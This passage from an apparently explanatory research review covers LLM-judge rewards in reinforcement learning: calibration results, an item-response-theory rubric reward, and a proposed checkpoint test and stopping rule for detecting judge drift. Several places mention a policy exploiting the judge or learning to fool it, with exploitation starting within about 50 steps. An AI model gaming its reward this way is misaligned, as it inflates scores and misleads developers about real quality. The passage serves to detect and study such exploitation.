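| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated reward | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward matched the answer key. Its 1.3-point lead over the token-probability judge could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1 points). Better calibration may have had limited influence because in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so neither judge could usefully rank the answers.

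Calibration was worse in a second experiment, which used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The average stated probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On mixed problems the reward had instead been too low, so a single correction for both sets would have made calibration worse on one. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, which would not change how the answers rank, but they did not test this in training.

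These results provide little evidence about ratings with several categories, because the verdicts are binary. With only one threshold, there is no spacing between thresholds to get wrong. The experiment also used only one subject, one training run per reward and a judge much larger than the policy. The authors work for FuturixAI, which built the favoured reward model.

### Estimating quality from a rubric during training

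Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used an item response model to calculate the reward itself. In this September 2026 study, a judge model decides whether a response satisfies each criterion in a rubric. The usual reward adds up the points for the satisfied criteria. Their method instead finds the quality z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, with

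P(response satisfies criterion j) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination. A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and criterion. The method also assumes beforehand that z is normally distributed around 0, which keeps the estimate finite when a response satisfies every criterion.

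Suppose a rubric has three one-point criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all discriminations are 1, and z has a standard deviation of 1. A response that satisfies only the easiest criterion gets z = −0.34, while one that satisfies only the hardest gets −0.25, although both earn one point. With a logistic curve in place of Φ, the two would tie, because the ranking would depend only on the sum of the satisfied criteria's discriminations.

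On Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the average share of satisfied criteria on four datasets by 1.7 percentage points compared with GRPO on rubric points. It was 0.2 points lower than GRPO on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had one training run, so the smaller differences are probably noise. The method also came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric while judging only half of the criteria, chosen as the most informative about the current responses.

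A single estimated quality, z, accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between verdicts on pairs of criteria. Much of the rest was between criteria with similar wording.

The network updates its estimates of difficulty and discrimination at every training step, using the policy's latest responses. This raised the final score by 0.5 points compared with keeping the network fixed, but it also means that z from step 10 and z from step 100 are not on the same scale. If the policy improves or learns to fool the judge, the higher pass rate can lower the criteria's estimated difficulties instead of raising z, because the model always assumes that z averages 0. GRPO can still compare responses within a group, but developers could not use z to track quality over time without independent scores.

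### A test for comparing checkpoints

Developers could combine these methods to test whether a multi-category expected score keeps its meaning during training:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and collect responses from the starting policy and each later checkpoint. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used a similar design, giving the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think.
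2. Get independent scores for these anchor responses from an answer checker or from people who do not know which checkpoint wrote them. Average at least two human scores to reduce noise.
3. Record the judge's full rating distribution for every response, and have the judge rate the starting responses again at each checkpoint. As *Who Drifted* (2026) explains for human-labelled anchors, a change in the scores of fixed responses must come from the judge. This matters most when a provider can update the judge without notice.
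4. Estimate the thresholds separately for each checkpoint. The gaps between thresholds need no independent scores, but only the independent scores can reveal a shift of all the thresholds together.
5. Subtract the expected score that the independent quality predicts from the judge's actual expected score. Test whether what is left correlates with length, tone or other qualities. A correlation that grows during training may identify what the policy is exploiting.
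6. Fit a model with a checkpoint term and its interaction with quality:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = bθ − τ_k + dC + eθC

θ comes from the independent scores, and C is 0 for the starting policy and 1 for the later checkpoint. A positive d means the later checkpoint gets higher ratings than its quality justifies at θ = 0. A negative e means the judge has become worse at separating good responses from bad ones.

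As a rough guide to sample size, suppose the judge's θ for a response typically differs by 1 from the value predicted from the independent quality. With 200 responses per checkpoint, the standard error of d is 0.1, so the test would usually detect a shift of 0.28, which is a little under 0.2 points of expected score near the middle of the scale.

### When to stop or recalibrate

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose a similar audit for replacing a judge with a newer version. Both versions rate the same research proposals, and the recommended action depends on what changed:

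- If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the scores barely separate sound proposals from flawed ones, developers should not use the new judge.
- If the ranking changed by more than it does when one version rates the proposals twice, they should rescore everything or keep the old judge.
- If only the general level of the scores changed, they can calibrate the new judge.

All three problems occurred. A new version of Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, while a new version of Qwen was mainly more lenient. A new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so a single correction for severity could not fix both shifts.

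During policy training the judge stays the same and the responses change, so developers can't compare two ratings of each response. They could use the independent scores in a rule like this:

- Stop training with this judge if independent quality has stopped rising while the expected score continues to rise, or if more than half of the ratings fall in one category.
- Repair the reward if quality is still rising but d and e account for more than a quarter of the increase in expected score. Resume from the last checkpoint that passed.
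- Otherwise, continue and test again. The first test should come early, since exploitation began within 50 steps on average in all of Wang's pairs.

Subtracting d from the log-odds is not enough to fix the reward. All the responses in a GRPO group come from the same checkpoint, so a uniform correction would mostly cancel. In the style example, the subtraction would correct the graph of progress, but the policy would still get a higher reward for more style. Developers would also have to reduce the judge's weight on style or rate accuracy separately.

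No study described here has run the whole test, and the cutoffs in this rule are untested.

| Part of the test | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Independent scores during training | Run with answer checkers by Agnihotri and Kapoor, Wang and Lyu and colleagues, for binary verdicts on mathematics |
| Checkpoint term | Wang ran a close equivalent for wrong answers only |
| Interaction with quality | Not run between checkpoints; Zhang and Yang found one between judge versions |
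| Thresholds for several categories | Not run between checkpoints; Yazdani and colleagues re-estimated the difficulty of binary criteria during training |
| Residual dimensions | Yazdani and colleagues tested dependence between criteria, but not whether new dimensions appeared during training |
| Rule for stopping or repairing | Not run in training; Zhang and Yang tested their rule on changes of judge |

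Collecting the independent scores would take the most work. For open-ended responses, five checkpoints with 200 responses each and two human scores per response would require 2,000 scores.
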